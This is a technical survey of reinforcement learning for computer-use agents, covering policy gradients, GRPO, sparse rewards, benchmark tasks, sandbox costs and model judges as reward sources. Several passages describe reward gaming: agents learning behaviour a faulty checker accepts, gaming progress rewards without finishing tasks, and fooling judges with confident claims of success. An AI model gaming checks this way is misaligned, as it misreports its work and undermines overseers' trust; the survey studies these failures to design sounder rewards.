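Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that raises its expected reward. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a popular modern version from first principles. For a computer-use agent, the derivation starts like this:

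1. The expected reward is J(θ) = Σ P(τ)R(τ), where the sum covers every possible trajectory τ, P(τ) is its probability and R(τ) is the checker's score.
2. P(τ) is a product. It multiplies the probability of each action under the policy, π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ), by the probability of each response from the computer.
3. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The computer's responses don't depend on θ, so their terms disappear from the gradient.

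The result is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | ℓ, hₜ, oₜ) ]

Each ∇log π term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make one action more likely. R(τ) multiplies the whole sum, so every action in the episode gets the same weight. The terms for the computer's behavior have dropped out, so computing the gradient doesn't require a formula for how Windows works.

In practice, developers subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward on that task, from the reward R. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, but it reduces the noise. The weight R − b, called the advantage, is positive when an episode did better than usual and negative when it did worse.

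Suppose an agent succeeds at the VLC task of setting the recordings folder in 20% of its attempts. In one attempt, it opens the preferences, finds the right setting, enters the correct path and then clicks "Cancel" instead of "Save". The reward is 0 and the advantage is −0.2, so training makes all of these actions less likely, including the correct ones. In another attempt, the agent opens the calculator twice for no reason but eventually saves the setting. Every action in that attempt gets an advantage of +0.8, including opening the calculator.

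Over enough episodes, these errors cancel. Finding the right setting is more common in successes than in failures, so on average training encourages it. But the number of episodes needed can be very large. If a good choice at one step raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, a standard calculation shows that an experimenter would need about 3,800 episodes with each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

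Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is the credit-assignment problem. Giving every action the same weight makes the gradient estimate noisy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason simple policy-gradient methods often need so many samples. A more direct test would be to restore the machine to the moment before a click, try a different click, and finish the episode both ways. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased measure of the click's effect, but every comparison requires extra episodes.

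### Longer episodes

The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. Typical agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang's survey. In one software-engineering setup, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A mistake on the third turn can cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) estimates how quickly the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps. One episode's estimate is (R − b) × Σuₜ, where R is the reward, b is the baseline and uₜ is the gradient term at step t. If the terms at different steps are uncorrelated, have similar variance and are only weakly related to the reward, their variances add up, so the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Going from 15 steps to 100 therefore requires about 6.7 times as many episodes for an equally precise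 estimate.

This is only an approximation, and it comes from a paper that proposes a rival training method. Its assumptions are also doubtful for computer use, where agents often fail by repeating an action that has no effect. The terms for the repeated actions tend to point in the same direction, so the variance grows faster than the number of steps.

Longer episodes also succeed less often. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 46% of 15-step tasks, 7.7% of 50-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks. Real agents can recover from some errors, so their success rates should fall less steeply.

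The rarity of successes may matter more than noise in the gradient. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested several training methods on short sequences, giving a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. Two standard methods made progress on the shorter sequences but did much worse on longer ones. One of them, without its usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, still got 66.6% of sequences wrong at length 7 and learned nothing meaningful beyond length 8. The paper concludes that the bottleneck was extracting a useful signal from rare successes, not gradient variance.

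### Comparing several attempts at one task

The method that did so badly there without its penalty is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and many teams now use it to train agents. Older methods such as PPO usually estimate the baseline with a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward from the current state. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same task G times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

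In the version that *ProCAP* (2026) describes, attempt i gets the advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + δ)

R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token the model produced during attempt i gets this weight.

With eight attempts and one success, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The successful attempt gets a weight of +2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. With four successes, each success gets +0.94 and each failure gets −0.94. With seven, each success gets +0.35 and the one failure gets −2.47. The weights in a group always add to zero.

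If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. The machines have run eight episodes, but the rewards don't change the model. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, independently on each attempt, the chance that all G attempts have the same result is (1 − p)^G + p^G.

| Chance of success | All 8 fail | All 8 succeed | Groups with no signal | Attempts per useful group |
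|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 104 |
| 5% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 24 |
| 12.5% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 12 |
| 25% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 95% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 24 |
| 99% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 104 |

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for pass rates of 1% and 5%, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that waste is lowest at 50%. A task that the agent nearly always passes wastes as many episodes as one that it nearly always fails.

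An agent's average score is a poor measure of this waste. An agent that scores 50% on a benchmark might have an even chance of passing each task, and then almost every group is useful. Or it might pass half the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and then 92% of groups are useless. OSWorld scores vary little between runs because agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks each time, which suggests that real agents are closer to the second case.

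The problem is also common when training other kinds of agent. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent on household tasks in a text-based game and found that an average of 42% of groups had no variation, with the share ranging from 10% to 90% during training. Groups in which every attempt failed were more common early on. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents with eight attempts per task, the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% to 51.4% under one agent framework. As the agent improved, groups in which every attempt succeeded increased faster than groups in which every attempt failed decreased. A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training as the agent improves.

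In the extreme case, the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training updates. The run had no bug, but the task was too hard for the model, so every attempt failed and there was no success to reinforce.

Even a useful group of attempts gives limited guidance. Hu and colleagues point out that when one attempt in eight succeeds, the seven failures all get the same negative weight. For example, an attempt that did everything except save the file gets the same penalty as one that never opened it.

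Larger groups are wasted less often. At a 5% success rate, all 32 attempts in a group fail only 19% of the time, but a group that size needs four times as many episodes as a group of eight. Some of those extra episodes bring diminishing returns. When Mishra and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, the gradients in each group were concentrated in about two directions whether the group had two, four or eight attempts, though the model learned faster with larger groups.

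*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a terminal, switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic. GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task. When tasks are long, this uses up time that the agent could spend on different tasks, and the whole group has to wait for its slowest attempt. A critic can also estimate whether the agent's chances of success improved during the episode, so different steps get different weights. But the critic is another large model to train, and it has few successes to learn from when rewards are rare.

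### How much information a result carries

Information theory puts a limit on what the checker's verdict can tell a model. For a pass-or-fail result with success probability p, the average information in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, the result of an episode provides one bit of information. At 5% it provides 0.29 bits on average, because failure is expected and so provides little information. At 1% it provides 0.08 bits. These figures don't depend on the length of the episode, so longer episodes provide less information per step. At a 5% success rate, a 15-step episode provides about 0.02 bits per step, and a 100-step episode about 0.003.

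An episode contains far more information than its final reward. An error message may show exactly what went wrong, and a person reading it would learn something from a single failure. The message is part of the model's input when it chooses its next action, but under the basic policy gradient, only the final reward determines whether training encourages that action. A recorded demonstration, by contrast, provides a target action at every step.

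### Few tasks, and a test that training spoils

OSWorld's 369 tasks and Windows Agent Arena's 154 are enough for a test but very few for training, especially after a developer removes the ones the agent always passes or always fails. Adding tasks is slow because each needs its own starting state and checker. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can run more than a thousand desktops at once, but still lists reliable reward functions as a limitation, because success is hard to define when a task involves several applications or small interface details.

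Training on the benchmark also spoils it as a test. An agent that has attempted the same spreadsheet task a hundred times may have learned where one button is rather than how to use spreadsheets. Because Windows Agent Arena took about two thirds of its tasks from OSWorld, training on either benchmark also spoils much of the other.

It is better to write separate training tasks and keep the whole benchmark for testing than to train on part of it. Holding out 100 of OSWorld's 361 usable tasks for testing would leave 261 for training and increase the margin of error on a score of 85% from 3.7 points to 7.0. Qin and colleagues wrote 244 training tasks in OSWorld's style that didn't overlap with the originals, and *HybridCUA* (2026) built its own training tasks on a desktop compatible with OSWorld.

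Checker errors do more harm in training than in testing. In a test, a false acceptance adds one task to the score. In training, if the other seven attempts in a group of eight fail, a false acceptance gives the wrong behaviour a weight of +2.47, the largest possible for a group of that size. If an agent completes a hard task in 1% of its attempts and the checker wrongly passes another 1%, half of the rewarded attempts are failures. The agent may then learn the behaviour that the checker wrongly accepts.

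Machine failures can also produce false zeros. *HybridCUA* gives aborted episodes a reward of zero but excludes them from the gradient, so the agent isn't penalised for a crash it may not have caused.

### What live episodes cost

Running hundreds of desktop environments at once takes a lot of computing resources. In *OSGym*, each virtual machine needs a disk of about 24 GB. Qin and colleagues reduced the total storage by letting machines share one disk image and storing only each machine's changes. For 128 machines, disk use fell from 3.1 TB to 366 GB, and the time to prepare each disk fell from 30 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

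They also found that putting many desktops on one large server is cheaper. With only a few desktops per server, processing power runs out first, because each desktop briefly needs a lot of it to open a program. With many desktops, these busy moments rarely coincide, so the limit becomes memory, which costs much less. Each desktop cost $2.10 a day on a server with 36 desktops and $0.23 a day on the cheapest server with 128.

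To test the system, Qin and colleagues had existing agents produce 2,863 trajectories, averaging 15 steps each. Run one after another, these would have taken 115,654 seconds, or about 32 hours. On 1,024 desktops they took 121 seconds, excluding setup, and renting the machines cost $43. Fine-tuning a model on the results then took about half a day on eight high-end GPUs. After further reinforcement learning, the model scored 56.3% on OSWorld-Verified. That score reflects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

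At these prices, desktops are a small part of the cost. An agent with a 1% success rate needs about 104 attempts to produce one useful group. At 40 seconds per attempt, the average in *OSGym*, those attempts take a little over an hour of desktop time, which costs about one cent. Running a large model on every screenshot costs more, and on average 96 of the 104 attempts produce no training signal.

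*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of the environment by letting parallel attempts share programs that are already running. Usually, each attempt starts its own copy of the same software. With sharing, each attempt still keeps its own files, settings and other data, and anything the system can't safely share stays separate.

Yan and colleagues compared this with ordinary Docker containers, running eight OSWorld environments at a time:

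| Measurement | Docker | CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 20.75 s | 5.84 s |
| Total time for the batch | 27.48 s | 8.94 s |
| Environments completed per second | 0.291 | 0.895 |
| Memory per environment | 2,654 MiB | 837 MiB |

Throughput rose by a factor of 3.08 with eight environments and 5.14 with 16. But preparation took three quarters of the Docker time in the eight-environment test, leaving only seven seconds for everything else. Saving the same 18.5 seconds would shorten a five-minute episode by only about 6%. For long episodes, the memory saving should matter more, because it lets a server hold about three times as many environments.

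To check that the cheaper environments still worked for training, Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in each system. They first fine-tuned it on a larger model's successful attempts, then trained it on 1,600 instances with eight attempts at each, or 12,800 episodes. Its OSWorld score rose from 21.61% to 25.48% with Docker (3.87 points) and from 22.16% to 26.04% with CUA-Sandbox (3.88 points). The gains are nearly identical, though a single run of each can't rule out a small difference.

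Yan and colleagues also report that Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 24.4% in Docker and 34.4% in CUA-Sandbox on the same tasks. Sharing programs shouldn't make a model better at its work. However, Yan and colleagues count unresolved environment errors as failures, so part of the gap may reflect how reliably the two systems ran. If so, an agent training in the less reliable one would be penalised for many failures it didn't cause.

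### Training on OSWorld itself

In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly on OSWorld and changed GRPO to handle groups in which every attempt fails. They started from UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model built for computer use, and gave it 16 attempts at each task. They kept the 128 tasks it completed at least once and dropped the other 241, about two thirds of the benchmark. Some of the dropped tasks were probably within reach, since an agent with a 5% chance of success fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

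The agent then went through the 128 tasks 15 times, making eight attempts at each task per pass, for 15,360 episodes in total. The system stored each successful trajectory. If all eight attempts at a task later failed, the system replaced one of them at random with a stored success, so the group had one reward of 1 and seven of 0. The store had a fixed size and discarded its oldest entries first, because trajectories from a much earlier version of the model are of little use for training the current one.

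Lu and colleagues also tightened the scoring. Some earlier work had replaced an agent's last action with FAIL when the agent ran out of steps, which earns credit on OSWorld's infeasible tasks even if the agent never recognised them as impossible. The strict scores below were calculated without this replacement.

| Model and scoring | Before training | GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, standard | 15.6% | 18.3% | 20.4% |
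| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, strict | 11.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, standard | 23.5% | 26.0% | 29.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, strict | 18.2% | 20.9% | 23.8% |

ARPO did better than GRPO in all four comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because a chart elsewhere in the paper shows ARPO at 27.3% instead of 29.9%. The lower figure would cut its lead over GRPO from 3.9 points to 1.3 points (about five tasks).

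These scores also come from a benchmark that includes the training tasks. The rise from 23.5% to 29.9% is about 24 tasks, all of which could be among the 128 the agent practised on. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained on only 32 of the 128 tasks and held out the other 96.

| UI-TARS-1.5 | 32 training tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
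| ARPO | 81.25% | 56.3% |

On the training tasks, ARPO's score rose by the equivalent of 12 tasks out of 32. On the held-out tasks, it rose by one task out of 96, and GRPO's fell by three. A gain of one task is too small to show that the agent improved at similar tasks it hadn't practised. Thirty-two tasks are very few to generalise from, and training on more varied tasks might work better, but a rising score on the training tasks isn't evidence of general skill.

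Lu and colleagues' other ablations, which each removed one part of the method, support the basic idea. The average training reward ended at 0.75 with stored successes and 0.65 without them. Training on the 128 selected tasks instead of the full set produced more variation within groups, which GRPO requires. It also produced higher rewards, but this is weak evidence of better learning because the selection had removed the hardest tasks.

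Live practice worked somewhat better than learning from stored attempts. With the same tasks and number of episodes, the agent scored 26.0% after live practice with GRPO and 21.8% after fine-tuning only on its own stored successes, which was below its score before training. DPO and KTO, which also learn from stored failures, gave 22.4% and 24.6%.

The training took a lot of machine time, even though the model was small and the tasks were short. One pass through the 128 tasks took more than six hours with eight environments and about 1.2 hours with 256. Using 32 times as many environments made a pass only about five times faster because a batch of 256 took 19 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for a batch of eight. At 1.2 hours per pass, collecting the episodes for all 15 passes takes about 18 hours.

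### The case for waiting until the end

Although a single reward at the end slows training, it has an advantage over rewarding progress along the way, because it accepts any route to the right result. In the VLC task, a bonus for opening the preferences window would favour one method and give nothing to an agent that edited the settings file directly. Xie and colleagues rejected scoring against recordings because of a more severe form of this problem.

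A single reward at the end also lets an agent make mistakes and correct them. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. Its training with ARPO included no specific reward for undoing mistakes. After training, it clicked the superscript button by accident, noticed the error on the screen and pressed Ctrl+Z to undo it. Its success rate on this task rose from 25% to 62.5%.

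Rewards for progress are easier to game than a single reward at the end. An agent rewarded for opening the right file or filling in a form can learn to do those steps without finishing the task. Hu and colleagues accept a training task only if 14 attempts to game its progress score all score zero. They also keep the progress reward small enough that a completed attempt always receives more reward than an incomplete one. A final check can have loopholes too, but the designer has to protect only one result instead of several intermediate ones.

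Intermediate rewards may also require a different training method. Mishra and colleagues show that standard GRPO becomes biased when rewards arrive during the episode. GRPO compares every step with the average for the whole task, so a late action gets credit for rewards the agent earned before taking it.

Bonatti and colleagues noted that Windows Agent Arena could reward partial completion with more complex evaluation functions, and left this as possible future work. Someone would have to decide, for each of the 154 tasks, which intermediate results deserve a reward regardless of the route the agent takes.

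## Getting more training signal from live environments

On present evidence, the most reliable way to get more training signal from a live environment is to train the agent on many more tasks that a script can check. Developers have also tried giving partial credit and replacing the checker with a model that judges the agent's work. In a small comparison, one such judge worked better as a training reward than OSWorld's own checkers. But judges are still poor at assessing single steps, where more detailed feedback would help most.

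### More tasks with checkers

Each OSWorld task took about three hours of human work, one for the setup and two for the checker. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, had AI agents do this work and produced 32,112 tasks, which would have taken people about 96,000 hours at OSWorld's rate. The tasks cover 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. Each one goes through four stages:

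1. A language model writes an instruction and lists the files and application data that the task needs.
2. An agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One puts a virtual machine in the starting state, and the other puts a second machine in the state that a correct attempt would leave.
3. Another agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It can read the instruction and inspect both machines, but it cannot see the Generator's scripts.
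4. A third agent runs the checker on both machines. If anything is wrong, the other two revise their work, for up to five rounds.

The Discriminator works separately because an agent that writes both parts tends to check whether its own script ran, not whether the task is complete. The pipeline accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

- The script for the starting state runs without errors.
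- The script for the finished state runs without errors.
- The checker gives the finished state a score of 1.
- The checker gives the starting state a score of 0.
- The checker uses none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as giving credit merely because a file exists.

These conditions test the checker on only two states, so a checker can meet them and still accept a nearly correct result. In the line-spacing task, a checker that examined only the first two paragraphs would meet all five conditions, but it would also pass an agent that double-spaced the whole document.

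Two further filters catch some of these faults. In the first, several language models vote on each task, and this removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the remaining tasks, and both the checker and a separate model score the results. If the two scores disagree, the Discriminator revises the checker. The second filter removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly because they were impossible or trivial. Together the filters rejected about 12% of the tasks that had met the five conditions.

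Wang and colleagues tested the tasks by training two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of them. They first fine-tuned the models on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained them with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, using the checkers' scores as the reward.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | After | WebArena before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
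| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The gains on OSWorld-Verified amount to about 27 and 38 tasks, though each of the largest runs happened only once. The smaller model's gain came from reinforcement learning, since it scored about 53% after fine-tuning, slightly below its starting score. Fine-tuning may still have made the reinforcement learning more effective.

The gains on WebArena were smaller. WebArena is the harder test of whether the skills carry over, because its sites were not among the 94 imitation websites, while CUA-Gym's desktop tasks use much the same kinds of software as OSWorld's.

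Training on more tasks produced higher scores. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The largest set gave the highest score, which was still rising when training stopped, while the two smaller sets levelled off closer to the starting score. This may help explain why Lu and colleagues' agent, which practised on only 32 OSWorld tasks, barely improved at the other tasks.

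The evidence for variety is weaker. In a separate imitation-learning test, spreading 3,000 trajectories over 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, while doubling the number of trajectories in those 80 environments helped much more. These results don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that quantity cannot substitute for variety.

Training also taught the smaller model to send 1.4 to 1.9 actions per step, up from about one, which cut the number of steps per episode by 33% to 45% without lowering its success rate. The model combined predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but waited for a new screenshot when the result was uncertain. It was not rewarded directly for combining actions, but attempts that finished within the step limit scored higher than those that ran out of steps.

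*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has fewer tasks but tested its checkers more closely. For each of 33 applications, an AI agent writes about 18 commands that report parts of the application's state, such as a browser's bookmarks or the contents of a spreadsheet cell. The checkers for individual tasks use these commands. A language model proposes tasks without seeing the commands, so that it doesn't suggest only what is easy to check. If a good task needs a new command, the agent adds it.

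To find faulty checkers, Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's. The two verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and in 76 the checker was wrong. The system automatically repaired 68 of these 76 checkers. On a separate set of 120 attempts that people had labelled, the checkers' agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

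The language model judge agreed with people on only 95 of those 120 attempts, compared with 113 for the repaired checkers. A judge working from screenshots can easily miss that an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. However, Wei and colleagues had left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check, such as connecting the right boxes in a diagram with an arrow. A judge might have done better than a checker on those.

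OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks, with an average of 6.9 checks each, and an attempt's score is the share of checks it passes. The small model EvoCUA-8B completed 10.9% of tasks but had an average score of 38.1%, so GRPO could often learn from a group of eight attempts even if all of them failed, because their scores would differ. Wei and colleagues offer the tasks for training, but their experiments only test existing agents.

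### Credit for intermediate goals

OpenComputer's checks, like those in *OSWORLD 2.0*, examine only the final state. Other benchmarks also check progress during the task. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its feasible Windows tasks about five checkpoints, such as "the target file is open". An agent keeps the credit even if it closes the file later. The checkpoints describe states instead of clicks, so an agent can reach them through a menu, a shortcut or a command.

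WindowsWorld has 181 tasks, 78% of which involve more than one application. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that reads images, judges each checkpoint and the final result. On 518 checkpoints from 100 tasks, it agreed closely with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.87). The best agent completed only about 20% of tasks, so most attempts would score zero under pass-or-fail scoring. Li and colleagues present the checkpoints as a way to evaluate agents, not to train them.

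OSWorld-Pro goes further and labels every step. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and an agent must usually finish one subgoal before it can start the next. For each step in recorded attempts, annotators marked which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

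A language model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then applies the same labels to new attempts. An agent passes a task if it completes every subgoal that the annotators considered feasible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest by this measure, at 77.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks are also longer and use more applications than OSWorld's, so it's unclear how much the scoring method affects the scores. The labels are more useful for showing where agents lose time.

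| Agent | Tasks passed | Clicks that made progress | Keyboard actions that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 73.7% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 54.8% | 5.1 | 20.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 78.2% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

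MiniMax M3 types fairly well but often clicks in the wrong place, for example just beside the button that closes a window. Its developers would probably gain more from improving its grounding than its typing. Even successful attempts can include many wasted steps. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point took 59 steps without making progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol also judges its own attempts. OSWorld-Pro argues that the model shows no obvious favouritism, since it ranks four other models above itself. But the three GPT-5.6 models rank in the top three by share of subgoals completed, so some favouritism remains possible.

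The judge is more accurate on subgoal completion than on step-by-step progress, which is the more useful label for training on individual steps. It correctly identified whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a human reviewer. On whether a single step made progress, it scored 74.7 out of 100 on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each answer, while the reviewer scored 94.1. People also agreed less about progress than about completion. For example, if an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that the step did or did not make progress.

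Judging the 305 attempts cost about $250, or 82 cents each. At that price, judging the 12,800 episodes in Yan and colleagues' small training run would cost about $10,500. Judging with GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 5 cents per attempt, but the model scored only 52.8 on progress.

OSWorld-Pro leaves using subgoals as training rewards to future work. Such rewards might favour particular ways of doing a task, because some subgoals describe the interface, such as choosing an option from a file menu. An agent that got the same result with a command could miss that subgoal.

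### How accurate are model judges?

A reward model can replace the checker. It takes the instruction and a record of the attempt as input, then scores the whole attempt or each step. Developers can use one for tasks that have no checker, including open-ended ones such as drawing a picture.

Its accuracy depends heavily on what it has to judge.

| Test | Material | Best single judge tested | Accuracy |
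|---|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | 272 OSWorld attempts | GLM-4.5V | 82.0% |
| CUARewardBench | 346 key steps | GLM-4.5V | 67.9% |
| OSReward | 1,019 attempts on four platforms | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% |
| OSReward, hard cases | 284 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% |
| ExeVR | Recordings from desktops and phones | ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% |

*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests judge models on steps that people had marked as especially helpful or harmful. About 53% of the steps were helpful, so calling every step helpful would score about 53%, not far below the best judge's 67.9%. The models it tested are now old, but OSWorld-Pro shows that newer models still have trouble judging progress.

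*CUARewardBench* also tests a stricter method that gives a verdict only when three judgments agree. For whole attempts, about 90% of its "success" verdicts and 93% of its "failure" verdicts were right. But the method gave no verdict on about a third of attempts and more than half of steps (calculated from the paper's published rates). Developers could run more episodes to replace the discarded attempts, but those attempts might be the most informative. The method has not yet been shown to work in reinforcement learning.

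*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger and more recent test, found that judges were too lenient. Across 27 models, they accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. On the hard cases, 70% of which were failures, even the best judge was no more accurate than one that always answered "fail".

This leniency is a serious problem when successes are rare. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91% of successes and 11% of failures on the full test. If an agent succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a judge with those rates would accept about 46 successes and 105 failures, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

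This is partly because judges rely on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with only 5% to 7% when they changed which screenshots were included. A judge can therefore pass a failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success.

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving out the agent's text. Its judge, ExeVRM, receives only the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step. It reached 84.7% accuracy on the paper's test, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues' judges usually received only the last five screenshots, so a full visual record may make up for the missing text. The two papers tested their judges on different attempts, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

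To train ExeVRM, Song and colleagues compiled ExeVR-53k, which contains about 53,000 labelled recordings. Many came from datasets of successful demonstrations, so they needed more failures. They had GPT-5.2 look at part of a successful recording, write a plausible instruction that the recording did not fulfil, and mark the step where the mismatch became clear. This makes failures easy to produce, but they may differ from real ones, in which an agent attempts the right task and gets a detail wrong. ExeVR-53k also includes about 23,000 OSWorld attempts by 30 agents, most of them real failures.

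Judging an attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 10 cents in Sun and colleagues' test, or about $100,000 per million attempts. They trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, that cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading judges. The larger one was 85.6% accurate on the full test and 62.7% on the hard cases.

### Training with SeekJudge

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tested directly whether a model judge can replace OSWorld's checkers in reinforcement learning. They found that a judge reads a decisive screenshot less accurately when it sees many others at the same time. SeekJudge therefore splits the work among four agents, which all run on the same 9-billion-parameter model:

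1. During the episode, the Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed. The Ground agent notes which element the action hit.
2. After the episode, the Seek agent reads these notes. If it needs a visual detail, it picks one screenshot and asks the Analyze agent a question about it. This can go on for eight rounds.
3. The Seek agent gives the attempt seven scores from 0 to 100 and puts each step in one of nine classes.

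The seven scores cover whether the goal is infeasible, whether it is ambiguous, how much the agent explored, how repetitive its path was, how strong the evidence of success is, how strong the evidence of failure is, and how much of the task is complete. A small statistical model combines them into one trajectory score. In reinforcement learning, the model leaves out infeasibility and ambiguity because they are the same for every attempt at a task. Three of the nine step classes are harmful, and a human-written rubric gives each class a numerical score.

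Most of the training labels came from other models. People labelled only about 20 trajectories, which Wan and colleagues used to refine the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged about 11,000 trajectories with help from Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the 9-billion-parameter model learned to imitate those judgments.

The reward for attempt i is:

Rᵢ = Sᵢ + (2 / Nᵢ) × Σₖ sᵢₖ

Here Sᵢ is the trajectory score, Nᵢ is the number of steps, and sᵢₖ is the score of step k. The formula adds twice the average step score to the trajectory score.

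This gives GRPO more to compare, because two failed attempts can now have different rewards. But credit assignment is still weak, because every step in an attempt gets the same weight. Suppose an agent in the VLC task takes three correct steps and then clicks "Cancel", and the judge scores these steps +1, +1, +1 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the step scores add 1 to the reward. If the other attempts in the group did worse, training will make all four actions more likely, including the click on "Cancel", because averaging discards which step the judge marked as wrong.

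Wan and colleagues also tried keeping the location by adding each step's score to that step's own reward. Compared with the averaged version, this changed success on the test tasks by the following number of points:

| Model | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

Inaccurate step labels may be part of the reason there is no consistent gain. On a set of 278 deliberately difficult attempts, SeekJudge found only 33% of the mistaken steps, and only 45% of the steps it flagged were actually mistakes. Averaging may work better because errors on individual steps partly cancel out.

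For the main comparison, Wan and colleagues trained separate agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress (a presentation program) and the operating system. The rewards came from OSWorld's checkers, SeekJudge or one of two other model judges. The table gives average success on held-out tasks, which OSWorld's checkers scored in every case.

| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
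| OSWorld's checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge beat the checkers by 5.1 points with one model and 1.5 with the other, an average of 3.3. Wan and colleagues estimate from repeated runs that this average has a standard error of 1.15 points. The standard error does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 12 to 24 tasks in each area, where a single task is worth 4 to 8 points.

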